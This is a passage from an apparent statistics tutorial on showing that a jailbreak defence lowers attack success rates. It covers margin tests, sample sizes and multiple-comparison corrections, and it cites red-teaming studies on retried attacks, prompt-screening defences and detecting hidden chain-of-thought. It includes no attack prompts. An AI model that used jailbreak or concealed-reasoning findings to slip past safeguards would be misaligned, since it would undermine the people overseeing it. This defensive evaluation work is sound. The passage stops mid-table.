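The reduction in the average ASR is the right figure for a claim about "fewer successful attacks", because it compares the numbers of successful attacks when each attack is used equally often. An attacker who can choose would use the first attack, against which D reduces the ASR by only 5%. If a paper reports the ASR for each attack separately, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

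### Three readings of a target

"D achieves at least a 20% reduction" could mean that the estimated reduction is above 20%, that it is above 20% and D is also significantly better than the baseline, or that the whole confidence interval is above 20%. To compare these readings, suppose that D's true reduction is exactly 20%, from an ASR of 20% to 16%, and that the defences disagree on 19% of requests. The probability of falsely claiming that D exceeds the target is then roughly as follows for each reading.

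| What the paper requires | D against B1 in the running example | Chance of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 20% | Met: 40% | 50% |
| Estimate above 20%, and a significant difference from zero | Met: 40%, p = 0.014 | 25% with 200 requests, 50% with 2,000 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval above 20% | Not met: about 11% | 2.5% |

A defence can meet the first requirement by chance. Even if the true reduction were only 10%, the estimate from 200 requests would exceed 20% in about 23% of studies.

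Adding a significance test against zero does not reliably prevent false claims, because it can show only that D is better than B1, not by how much. With 200 requests, it happens to filter out some false claims because a lead must be at least about 6 points to be significant. With 2,000 requests, a much smaller lead is significant, so the test removes hardly any of the estimates above 20%, and the chance of a false claim returns to 50%.

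Only the third requirement shows that D meets the target. If the claim covers every baseline, the lower end of each interval must be above 20%, by the same intersection-union argument as for "better than all".

### The test on the log ratio

The null hypothesis for a 20% target is that D's true ASR is at least 80% of B1's. Let *a* be the number of requests on which both defences fail (13), *b* the number on which only B1 fails (27), and *c* the number on which only D fails (11). The ratio of the two ASRs is

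R = (a + c)/(a + b) = 24/40 = 0.6,

and the relative reduction is 1 − R, or 40%.

The usual method uses the natural logarithm of R. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) explains that the sampling distribution of a ratio of two proportions can be skewed, especially in small samples, while the distribution of its logarithm is usually fairly symmetric. A normal approximation therefore works better on the log scale. The logarithm also turns the ratio into a difference, ln R = ln(D's ASR) − ln(B1's ASR).

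The variance comes from the delta method, which replaces a curve with a straight line near the estimate. A small change in a proportion *p* changes ln *p* by about that change divided by *p*. Writing *p*_D and *p*_B for the two ASRs, the variance is approximately

Var(ln R) = Var(p_D)/p_D² + Var(p_B)/p_B² − 2 × Cov(p_D, p_B)/(p_D × p_B).

*Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) uses the same expression for another pair of quantities measured on the same patients. With *n* requests, substituting the counts gives

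- 1/(a + c) − 1/n for the first term,
- 1/(a + b) − 1/n for the second,
- 2 × [a/((a + b)(a + c)) − 1/n] for the covariance term.

The 1/n parts cancel. Putting the rest over a common denominator gives [(a + b) + (a + c) − 2a]/((a + b)(a + c)), and so

Var(ln R) = (b + c)/((a + b)(a + c)).

For D against B1, the variance of ln R is 38/(40 × 24) = 0.0396, and the standard error is its square root, 0.199. The 95% interval for ln R is ln 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.199. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.41 and 0.89, or a relative reduction of 11% to 59%.

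To test the target, the group compares ln R with ln 0.8 instead of with zero:

z = (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6)/0.199 = 1.45.

The one-sided p-value is 0.074, which is above 0.025 (the one-sided equivalent of the running example's level) and also above 0.05. The group can claim that D is better than B1 under this attack and that the reduction is at least 11%, but not that it is at least 20%.

*Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) includes a medical example that we can use to check the formula. The example compares deaths in 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, one with a fungal infection and one without. There were 42 deaths in one group and 30 in the other, with 20 and 8 discordant pairs. The formula gives a standard error of √(28/(42 × 30)), or 0.15, the same as the paper's figure.

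If D and B1 had been tested on separate sets of requests, the variance would have no covariance term. It would be 1/24 − 1/200 + 1/40 − 1/200, using the formula for independent groups in *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power*. The interval would widen to between 4% and 62%, and the p-value for the 20% target would rise to 0.11.

Hirji and Fagerland also show how to recover the paired table from a published p-value. Suppose a paper reports only the totals, 40 and 24, and a p-value of 0.0094 from the normal-curve version of McNemar's test, which corresponds to z = 2.60. Since z = (b − c)/√(b + c) and b − c = 16, b + c is about (16/2.60)² ≈ 38, so b = 27 and c = 11. A reader can then test any target. The method works only if the paper names the version of the test and gives the p-value to about two significant digits.

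### Clustered and sparse data

A second version of the test avoids logarithms. For each request, the group takes D's outcome minus 0.8 times B1's outcome, counting a successful attack as 1 and an unsuccessful one as 0. If D's true ASR is 80% of B1's, the expected mean of these scores is zero. In the running example their mean is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.027, so z is −1.50 and the one-sided p-value is 0.067, close to the result on the log scale.

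This version also handles clustering. With six attacks, the group sums the six scores for each request and tests whether the mean of the 200 totals is below zero. The sign-flip test no longer works because it assumes that D and B1 are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is not true if D's ASR is 80% of B1's.

Both versions rely on a normal approximation, which can make p-values too small. Medical statisticians have studied closely related tests for non-inferiority, meaning that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Jin, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Two new methods for non-inferiority testing of the ratio in matched-pair setting*, note that one improved large-sample test still exceeds its nominal false positive rate in some cases. A p-value just under the threshold is therefore worth checking with an exact method or a simulation.

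The approximation is worst when few attacks succeed. If D stops every attack, ln R is undefined and the log-scale interval can't be calculated. The second version still gives a result, but an unreliable one. If B1 fails on 4 of 200 requests and D on none, the second version gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for a reduction of at least 20%. That is too small, because the exact one-sided p-value for any reduction at all is 0.0625, and the evidence for a reduction of at least 20% can't be stronger than the evidence for any reduction.

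A target in percentage points requires a separate test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a standard test by Nam and matching confidence intervals by Tango. A simple approximation for the running example subtracts the target from D's 8-point lead and divides by the standard error of 3.0 points. For a target of 4 points, which is 20% of B1's observed ASR, the p-value is 0.09. This differs from the p-value for the relative target because the 4 points are fixed, while the relative target varies with B1's ASR, which is an estimate.

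### How many requests a target needs

On the log scale, the number of requests needed is

N = (z₁₋α + z_power)² × ψ/(p_B × p_D) / [ln((1 − t)/R)]²,

where α is the one-sided level, ψ is the share of requests on which the defences disagree, *t* is the target and R is the true ratio of the ASRs. If the true rates are those observed in the running example, the group needs about 750 requests for 80% power to show a reduction of at least 20%, at a one-sided level of 0.025. With 200 requests, it has only 30% power.

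| Claim, if the true reduction is 40% | Requests for 80% power | Requests for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Better than B1 | 240 | 320 |
| At least 10% fewer successful attacks | 380 | 510 |
| At least 20% fewer | 750 | 1,010 |
| At least 30% fewer | 2,600 | 3,500 |

The 240 in the first row is slightly more than the 226 from the formula for a difference in ASR, because the two approximations differ. The gap between the target and the true reduction matters most. If they are equal, the test will succeed only 2.5% of the time, however many requests are used. A group that expects a 40% reduction should therefore set its target below 40%.

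Even 750 requests is more than AdvBench's 520, the largest of the four jailbreak datasets compared earlier. With separate requests for each defence, the group would need about 1,075 per defence. Clustering multiplies these figures by the design effect.

Low ASRs raise the required number of requests much further. If B1's ASR were 2%, D's 1.2% and the rate of disagreement 1.9%, all a tenth of their values in the example, the group would need ten times as many requests, or about 7,500. The precision of a ratio depends on the number of successful attacks, which become rarer as defences improve. A 20% target against a very strong baseline may be impossible to test on existing datasets.

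### Justifying the target

A 20% target needs a justification, most directly the harm it would prevent. Out of 10,000 attacks, a 20% relative reduction prevents 400 successes if the baseline's attack success rate is 20%, but only 40 if that rate is 2%. Preventing those 40 could still matter more if the requests are much more dangerous.

The benefit also has to outweigh any loss of usefulness. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, the defence wrongly refuses an extra 1% of harmless requests, and the operator would accept 500 wrongful refusals to prevent one successful attack. The defence then adds about ten wrongful refusals per 1,000 requests, so it has to prevent at least 10/500 = 0.02 successful attacks over the same requests. Since only one of those requests is an attack, the ASR has to fall by at least 2 percentage points. This is a relative reduction of 10% from an ASR of 20%, 20%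 from 10%, and 100% from 2%, so a single relative target can't reflect this calculation for all baselines.

Attackers can also retry. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. If a defence lowers the chance per attempt by 20%, to 0.8%, the chance over 90 attempts is still 51%. The relative reduction is therefore only 14% over 90 attempts, and it would be about 2% over 392. The attacker can cancel out the defence by making 25% more attempts, which is a small obstacle if each attempt takes little effort. Cancelling out a fivefold reduction would require five times as many attempts.

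Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of retrying on Llama 2 7B, using 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. A language-model judge counted no successes with one reply per request, but counted a success for half the requests with 100 replies each. A second method, which treats any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, put the ASR at 100%, though some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The target should therefore state the number of attempts and the judge. The loss from retrying is smaller when a defence blocks some requests completely.

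The target should also be larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same baseline. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same attack several times on the undefended Vicuna-7B model, using 100 harmful requests. Outcomes from two independent runs correlated at only 0.62. At an ASR of 74%, this implies that two identical runs would disagree on about 15 of the 100 requests. Their ASRs could easily differ by 7 points, which would look like a relative reduction of almost 10% even though the defence had not changed.

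This variation is more serious when results are broken down by category. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, includes a check that ran 60 cases three times. The total ASR was fairly stable, and in 27 of 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But the categories average only two cases each, so one changed outcome moves a typical category's ASR by 50 percentage points. A 20% reduction target for each category would be meaningless with so few cases.

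The margin test allows for outcomes that vary independently between requests, because they add to the discordant counts, but not for anything that shifts a whole run. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that querying some models through a hosted service changed ASRs by up to 1 to 3 points. From a baseline of 4%, a drop of 1 point looks like a 25% reduction. The paper also reports that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5% after the attack prompts were released, probably because of safety patches. The group can look for such shifts by running B1 at least twice, on different days, and calculating the "reduction" from one run to the other. If this reduction is often near 20%, the target is too low or the setup is too unstable.

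A target also needs to specify which attacks it covers. One defence that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested uses a separate model to screen prompts and replies. It cut the ASR from 74% to 3%, a relative reduction of 96%, under an attack that searches for effective combinations of sentences. With the same defence, the ASR was 19% under another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, even though this attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

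### A precedent from vaccine trials

In June 2020 the FDA set a target for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew how well they would work. Vaccine efficacy is a relative reduction, the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease compared with a placebo. Its guidance, which the FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) reprints, recommended that the estimated efficacy for the main outcome of a placebo-controlled trial be at least 50%, and that the lower bound of its confidence interval, adjusted for multiple testing where necessary, be above 30%.

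The second condition is the margin test, with a target of 30%. A trial with an estimated efficacy of exactly 50% would need about 150 cases of disease in total for an ordinary 95% interval to stay above 30%. The first condition matters more in very large trials. A vaccine with an estimate of 40% and a lower bound of 38% would fail it, even though its efficacy was almost certainly above 30%. Because the two conditions test different things, a paper on a defence could also state both an estimate to aim for and a lower limit to prove.

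The FDA did not derive the 50% from a formula. A week later Peter Marks, who directed its centre for vaccines, said, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No". Mezher (2020), in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*, reports his reasoning that with a much lower figure, the lower bound could include vaccines with very little effect, while with a figure of 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until the population had become immune through infection. According to Heidt's *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, experts disagreed about whether 50% was too low or too demanding. A target can apparently be a judgement, as long as it is set before the results and the reason for it is stated.

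The choice of outcome can decide whether a product passes. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* reports that, in a trial of CureVac's vaccine, the estimated efficacy was 48.2% when every case of COVID-19 counted and 70.7% when mild cases were left out. Only the second estimate is above 50%. A defence could likewise miss its target for harmful replies overall but meet it for the most dangerous ones, so the group has to choose the main outcome beforehand.

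The FDA also set a different standard for comparisons with a vaccine already proven to work. The lower bound for relative efficacy only had to be above −10%, so the new vaccine could be slightly worse. Requiring a defence to allow 20% fewer successful attacks than every baseline applies the same standard to comparisons with an undefended model and with the best existing defence, although the standard is much harder to meet against the best defence. A defence that only matches the best one could still be worth having if it is cheaper or refuses fewer harmless requests.

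By October 2023, the FDA had dropped the 50% and 30% figures. Its *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) requires only that the estimate and the lower bound be "appropriately justified". The earlier figures suited an emergency with no existing vaccine, and they don't support using the same numbers, or 20%, for jailbreak defences.

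## Correcting for several baselines

Whatever the margin, a claim that D beats its baselines involves more than B1. Suppose the group runs the exact test against all four baselines under the same attack. D is ahead each time, with two-sided p-values of 0.004 against B2, 0.014 against B1, 0.030 against B3 and 0.045 against B4. All four are below 0.05, but the group can claim that D beats one, two or four baselines, depending on the correction.

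### Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg

Under the Bonferroni rule, the group compares each p-value with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Only the p-value of 0.004 is small enough, so the group can claim that D beats B2 but no other baseline.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each rejection:

1. 0.004 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so reject the null hypothesis for B2.
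2. 0.014 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so reject the one for B1.
3. 0.030 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so stop.

The procedure never gets to B4, whose 0.045 would have been below the last threshold of 0.05.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that Holm's procedure controls the FWER despite its looser thresholds. Suppose that N of the four null hypotheses are true. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at most a 5% chance that any of their p-values is at or below 0.05/N. If none of them is, the procedure has rejected only false null hypotheses when it reaches the first true one. At least N hypotheses then remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/N. The p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops without a false rejection.

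The proof assumes nothing about how the tests depend on each other. Holm's procedure also rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that it easily gives joint confidence intervals. However, Holm's procedure may not reject any more hypotheses than Bonferroni. When Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices, both procedures rejected the same 36 null hypotheses.

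Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, uses the same thresholds as Holm but starts from the largest p-value. As soon as one p-value meets its threshold, the procedure rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Here the largest, 0.045, is below 0.05, so the group rejects all four at the first step. If it had been 0.060, the procedure would have gone on to compare 0.030 with 0.025, and then 0.014 with 0.0167, and would have rejected only two. (The similarly named Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR instead.)

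An adjusted p-value is the smallest alpha at which a procedure would reject a given null hypothesis, so readers can compare it directly with 0.05. Holm's procedure sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies them by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and raises any result that is smaller than the one before it. Hochberg's procedure uses the same products but lowers any result that is larger than the one after it.

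| | B2 | B1 | B3 | B4 | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.045 | |
| Bonferroni | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.180 | Any |
| Holm | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Any |
| Hochberg | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.045 | Independence or positive dependence |
| "Better than all" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | Any |

Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value has no meaning on its own, because it can depend on the other p-values in the family. For example, B1's Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.042 would rise to 0.056 if the group added a fifth baseline with a large p-value.

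### Why the verdicts don't contradict each other

Hochberg's procedure rejects the null hypotheses for B3 and B4, but Holm's doesn't. The two results are consistent, because failing to reject a null hypothesis is not a claim that it is true. Each procedure uses the four p-values to decide which null hypotheses to reject, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting any true one if its assumptions hold.

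The last row of the table shows the all-or-nothing rule for "better than all", which succeeds here because every p-value is at or below 0.05. The group may therefore also say that D beats B3, since that is part of the claim. The rule can use such a loose threshold because it allows no partial claims. If B4's p-value had been 0.060, the group could not have claimed any wins under this rule, not even over B2, which had a p-value of 0.004. Holm's procedure would still have given two wins.

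Trying the all-or-nothing rule first and falling back on Holm's procedure if that fails gives a group two ways to make a false claim, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds under every kind of dependence between the tests. With two baselines, this combination is exactly Hochberg's procedure, which is why Hochberg's procedure needs an assumption about dependence that Holm's doesn't.

Hochberg's method requires test statistics that are independent or have a fairly strong form of positive dependence, according to Huang and Hsu in *Hochberg's step-up method*. For example, normally distributed statistics qualify if they are correlated only because they all contain the same source of noise, with the same sign. D's comparisons come close to this because they all contain the noise in D's results.

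Negative dependence, where a small p-value in one test tends to go with a large one in another, can push the error rate for one-sided tests slightly above the guaranteed level. *Hochberg Procedure Under Negative Dependence* (Gou and Tamhane, 2018) derives upper bounds on the error rate for a broad class of negatively dependent p-values. At an alpha of 0.05, the bounds are 5.25% for two tests and 5.03% for three. In the paper's simulations of three, five and seven tests, the rate never exceeded 5%. The paper also cites proofs that the underlying test is valid for two-sided tests under both positive and negative dependence. Hochberg's procedure is therefore defensible for D, though Holm's is easier to defend.

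The group has to choose its procedure before seeing the p-values. If it runs every procedure and reports the one with the most rejections, none of the guarantees applies.

### Dunnett's procedure

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests. When the dependence is known, a less strict threshold is enough. Charles Dunnett derived such thresholds for experiments that compare several treatments with one control group in his 1955 article *Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. In the running example, D takes the place of the control. A control is usually the old method and D is the new one, but the method only requires that one group be part of every comparison.

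Measured in standard errors, the four p-values correspond to leads of 2.88, 2.46, 2.17 and 2.00. Dunnett's procedure asks how large the largest of four such leads could easily be if D were no different from any baseline. Let *u* be the noise in D's ASR and *v*ₖ the noise in the ASR of baseline k, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The lead over baseline k is then (*v*ₖ − *u*)/√2 standard errors. The four leads are correlated because they share *u*, but for any fixed value of *u* they are independent. The chance that all four lie between −c and c is therefore a fourth power, averaged over the possible values of *u*:

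∫ φ(u) × [Φ(u + c√2) − Φ(u − c√2)]⁴ du,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ gives the probability below a point. Setting this to 0.95 gives c ≈ 2.44. Bonferroni needs 2.50, and independent tests would need 2.49.

D's lead over B1 is 2.46 standard errors, which exceeds Dunnett's threshold of 2.44 but not Bonferroni's 2.50, so D beats B1 only under Dunnett's procedure. Dunnett's advantage is generally small. To detect an 8-point lead over one baseline with 80% power, the group would need about 310 requests with Dunnett's procedure and 320 with Bonferroni.

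A step-down version of Dunnett's test lowers the critical value after each rejection, as Holm's procedure does. Once D has beaten B2 and B1, two comparisons remain and the critical value is 2.21. B3's 2.17 is just below that, so this version also stops at two wins. For three one-sided comparisons at the 0.05 level, Huang and Hsu give critical values of 2.062, 1.916 and 1.645 for step-down Dunnett, and 2.128, 1.960 and 1.645 for both Holm and Hochberg.

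Dunnett's original procedure has the advantage of giving joint confidence intervals. In 95% of studies, all of these intervals contain their true differences. The joint interval for D's lead over B1 is 0.6 to 15.4 points, compared with 2 to 14 points when the interval is calculated for that comparison alone.

The critical value of 2.44 applies to large samples. It is higher with few observations because the standard errors are less certain. If the group trained each of the five defences with five seeds and compared the average ASRs, it would have 20 degrees of freedom (five defences times four, because estimating each average takes one degree of freedom). *Critical Values of the Dunnett Test* (2015), which reproduces part of Dunnett's 1964 table, gives 2.65 for this case and 2.51 for 60 degrees of freedom.

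### Resampling for yes-or-no outcomes

Dunnett's calculation assumes normally distributed results, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the comparisons. Attack outcomes fit these assumptions only roughly. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate, so a defence with a 12% ASR has less noise than one with 20%. If all four baselines had an ASR of 20%, and every pair of defences were as correlated across requests as D and B1 are, the correlation between comparisons would be about 0.40. The critical value would then be between 2.44 and 2.49, and B1's 2.46 might no longer exceed it.

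The baselines can also resemble each other. If B3 and B4 are the same steering method at two strengths, they will mostly fail on the same requests, so D's leads over them will be correlated. The two comparisons then amount to little more than one, and neither Bonferroni nor Dunnett's table accounts for this overlap.

Resampling methods estimate the dependence from the data. Westfall and Young published one in 1993, and Romano and Wolf published another in 2005. Hemerik treats both as versions of one method, called maxT, which can use either permutations or bootstrap samples. For D and its baselines, the bootstrap version works as follows:

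1. For each request, subtract D's outcome from each baseline's outcome, which gives four differences. If there are several attacks, average each difference over them. For each baseline, divide the mean difference by its standard error to get the observed statistic.
2. Draw 200 requests with replacement, keeping the four differences for each request together.
3. For each baseline, take the mean difference in the resampled data, subtract the original mean difference, and divide by the resampled standard error. The subtraction centres the statistics on zero, as they would be if the null hypotheses were true.
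4. Record the largest of the four absolute values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is the critical value. Reject every null hypothesis whose observed statistic, ignoring its sign, is larger.
6. Remove the rejected baselines, find the maxima over those that remain, and compare again. Stop when there are no new rejections.

*Multiple tests of association with biological annotation metadata* (2008) describes the version without step 6 and defines the adjusted p-value as the share of maxima that exceed the observed statistic.

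Keeping the four differences together in step 2 preserves the dependence between them. If two baselines are nearly identical, their resampled statistics are nearly identical too, and the maximum is hardly larger than it would be for one of them. If all four were identical, the critical value would drop to about 1.96. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) explains that the Romano-Wolf method is less conservative than Bonferroni or Holm because it uses this dependence. The difference can be large when there are many related tests. On one dataset that Hemerik analysed, Holm's procedure rejected 53 null hypotheses and maxT rejected 74.

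A permutation version could shuffle the labels of the five defences within each request but, unlike the bootstrap, it would treat all five as interchangeable. If B2 is much worse than the others, shuffling mixes its failures into the comparison of D with B1 and distorts the noise estimate for that comparison.

The bootstrap's guarantee is only asymptotic. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) points out that the Romano-Wolf method relies on approximating the joint distribution of the test statistics. That approximation is poor when few attacks succeed. If D and B3 disagreed on only four of the 200 requests, about 1.8% of the bootstrap samples (0.98²⁰⁰) would contain none of the four. In those samples, the standard error would be zero and the test statistic undefined. Applying Holm's procedure to exact McNemar p-values is safer in such cases.

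### Four comparisons or ten

If the group corrects for all ten pairs of defences instead of the four that include D, the test becomes stricter to account for six comparisons between baselines that the group may not care about. The Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.005, and D's lead over B2 is still significant. Tukey's procedure, the all-pairs counterpart of Dunnett's, has a critical value of about 2.73, so D's lead over B1 is no longer significant. Detecting an 8-point lead with 80% power takes about 365 requests instead of 310.

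All ten pairs belong in the family if the paper ranks the defences, or if the group looks at the results before deciding which defence to promote. The smaller family is acceptable for D because the group named D in advance.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, 2,000 times over. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level without a correction gave a family-wise error rate (FWER) of 0.192. Six independent tests would have given 0.265, but these tests are correlated because they share models. A Bonferroni correction reduced the FWER to 0.042.

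He then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm. One of these three was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0034 in a mixed-effects model of the same data, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

One advantage of testing all pairs is that the null hypotheses are logically linked. If D is no better than B1 and B1 is no better than B2, then D can't be better than B2. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such links to rank models scored on the same items. Five defences have 541 possible orderings, counting ties, and the method discards those that the data contradict and reports what the remaining orderings have in common. The same idea improves Holm's procedure. Once one pair of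 defences is known to differ, at most six of the other nine pairs can be equal, which happens when four of the five defences tie. The next threshold can therefore be 0.05/6 instead of 0.05/9. Comparing D only with its four baselines brings no such gain, because D could tie with any subset of them.

### Running an overall test first

Mandujano Reyes recommends first running one overall test of whether the models differ, such as an analysis of variance (ANOVA), and then running corrected pairwise tests only if it is significant. The overall test had a false positive rate of 0.052 in his simulation, but all four models there were equally good. The result therefore shows only weak control of the family-wise error rate, which is control when every null hypothesis is true. A paper on defences needs strong control, which holds whichever null hypotheses are true.

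The difference matters most if researchers skip the correction whenever the overall test is significant. This is Fisher's least significant difference procedure, and Hemerik notes that it gives only weak control. Suppose that D, B1, B2 and B3 are equally good and that B4 is the undefended model, with a far higher ASR. The overall test is then almost certain to be significant because of B4 alone. D's three uncorrected tests against B1, B2 and B3 would produce at least one false positive 14% of the time if they were independent, and somewhat less often because they share D. Most papers on defences include an undefended model, so their overall tests will nearly always be significant and will provide almost no evidence about D.

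With only three defences, Fisher's procedure controls the FWER. If all three are equal, the overall test limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. If they aren't all equal, at most one pair is equal, so only one true null hypothesis can be wrongly rejected. This reasoning does not hold for four or more defences.

When the pairwise tests have their own correction, as Mandujano Reyes recommends, the overall test doesn't raise the error rate, but it adds no protection either. It can also reduce power, because one real difference among five defences may be too diluted to make the overall test significant, even though Holm's procedure would have found it. An overall test is worth running if the group wants to know whether the choice of defence matters, but it isn't needed for the claim about D.

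### Which defence could be the best?

Since being better than the best baseline means being better than all of them, the all-or-nothing rule already gives a yes-or-no answer. When the answer is no, a reader may still want to know which defences remain in contention. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method that Jason Hsu developed, answers this with a confidence set that contains the truly best defence with 95% probability. A defence i stays in the set if, for every other defence j,

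ASRᵢ − ASRⱼ ≤ c × SEᵢⱼ,

where SEᵢⱼ is the standard error of the difference. In other words, the method drops a defence only if some other defence does significantly better.

Dunnett's procedure gives the right value of c. The set misses the best defence only if one of the other four appears significantly better, and those four comparisons all share the best defence. This holds whichever defence is best. The tests are one-sided, so for four comparisons c is about 2.16.

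D's leads are 2.88, 2.46, 2.17 and 2.00 standard errors. The method drops B2 and B1, and only just drops B3. If no baseline does significantly better than another, the confidence set consists of D and B4. Under the all-or-nothing rule, however, D beat all four baselines, including B4. As with Holm's procedure, each defence dropped from the confidence set is a separate claim, and all of these claims have to be right at once, so the set needs a stricter threshold than a rule that makes a single claim about D. The group again has to decide in advance whether to report the confidence set or the all-or-nothing result.

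Such sets can be large for language models. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) applies a paired-bootstrap version of Hsu's method to six tasks calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models. When the prompts were redrawn, the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time, and on some data it never was.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, these two models came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%. They grouped thirteen models into a leading tier using overlapping 80% ranges of each model's rank, so the tier is not a 95% confidence set.

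Better methods and more data can shrink the set. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes a correction that concentrates on the models near the top. The correction gave smaller sets than a Bonferroni-style one in all but one of the paper's leaderboard problems. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, it narrowed the set to a single model. The set is also easy to report for a table of five defences, and writing "Either D or B4 could be the best" is more informative than putting D's ASR in bold.

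## Handling many metrics and attack types

A Bonferroni correction for all 72 of the group's comparisons sets the threshold at about 0.0007. D's four p-values under the first attack were 0.004, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.045, so none would pass. But the group doesn't want to make 72 separate claims. It can use a much looser threshold for its most important claim if it decides beforehand which claim that is and which tests support it.

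### Grouping tests by the claim they support

The FWER depends on which tests belong to the family, and this choice can matter more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a fine-tuning method with ordinary fine-tuning for warmth. It covers four models in two experiments, each with a jailbreak test and a red-teaming test. This makes 16 p-values, of which 13 are below 0.05. The paper divides alpha by four, for the four models tested on each metric, and eight p-values pass. Dividing by 16 would leave six. Four families, each with a 5% error rate, can have up to a 20% chance of at least one false positive across all 16 tests. The smaller families therefore suit a claim about one metric in one experiment, but not a claim that the method works on at least one of the 16 tests.

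A sensible rule is to put tests in the same family if a success in any of them would support the same claim. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) grouped their tests this way in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They built a score for how closely a model's ordinary replies resemble its replies when told to reason step by step. Their primary family had 16 tests, of which seven were significant without correction and six under Holm's procedure. Another 24 tests repeated the main result with part of the score left out. These formed a separate family because they only checked a claim that the primary family had already tested. All 24 remained significant after correction.

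Eight of the 16 primary tests were controls, such as simple arithmetic, on which the score should be near zero. Only one result lost significance under Holm's procedure, a control whose p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.46. Correction usually makes it harder for authors to get the result they want, but it makes it easier for controls, where they want a non-significant result. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result does not show that the score is zero.

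Families of tests can also follow the structure of the data. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a chatbot for one style changes others, for example whether asking it to be friendly makes it seem less professional. Thirteen styles give 156 ordered pairs, and testing these on eight models in two kinds of conversation gives 16 sets of 156 tests, or 2,496 in all.

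| Correction within each set of 156 | Significant tests out of 2,496 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,798 |
| Holm | 1,400 |
| Bonferroni | 1,347 |

Without correction, chance alone would produce about 125 significant results, so most of the 1,798 must be real. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0003 within a set and would be 0.00002 for a single family of 2,496. Correcting within each set is right for a claim about one model in one kind of conversation, but it isn't enough for a claim picked from all 16 sets. If every null hypothesis were true and the sets were independent, the chance of a false positive in at least one set would be up to 56%.

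A correction for multiple tests also can't fix p-values that were too small before the correction. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studies whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with tools. Of its 18 planned comparisons, 16 remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the tests pool repeated runs as if they were independent. With one run per configuration, 13 of those 16 remain significant. The paper also reports breakdowns by scenario with uncorrected p-values and labels them exploratory, which is an honest way to present unplanned comparisons.

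### An ordered plan for D

Once the tests are in families, the group can order the families instead of dividing alpha among them. In a fixed-sequence procedure, the group tests each hypothesis at the full 0.05, in an order set beforehand, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Gatekeeping applies the same rule to families, so the group tests each one only if the one before it has succeeded. Drug trials often use such plans for their secondary outcomes.

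Suppose the group names the first attack as its main test because it is the strongest published attack that can be run directly against all five defences. The group's plan could be as follows.

| Order | Claim | Tests | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
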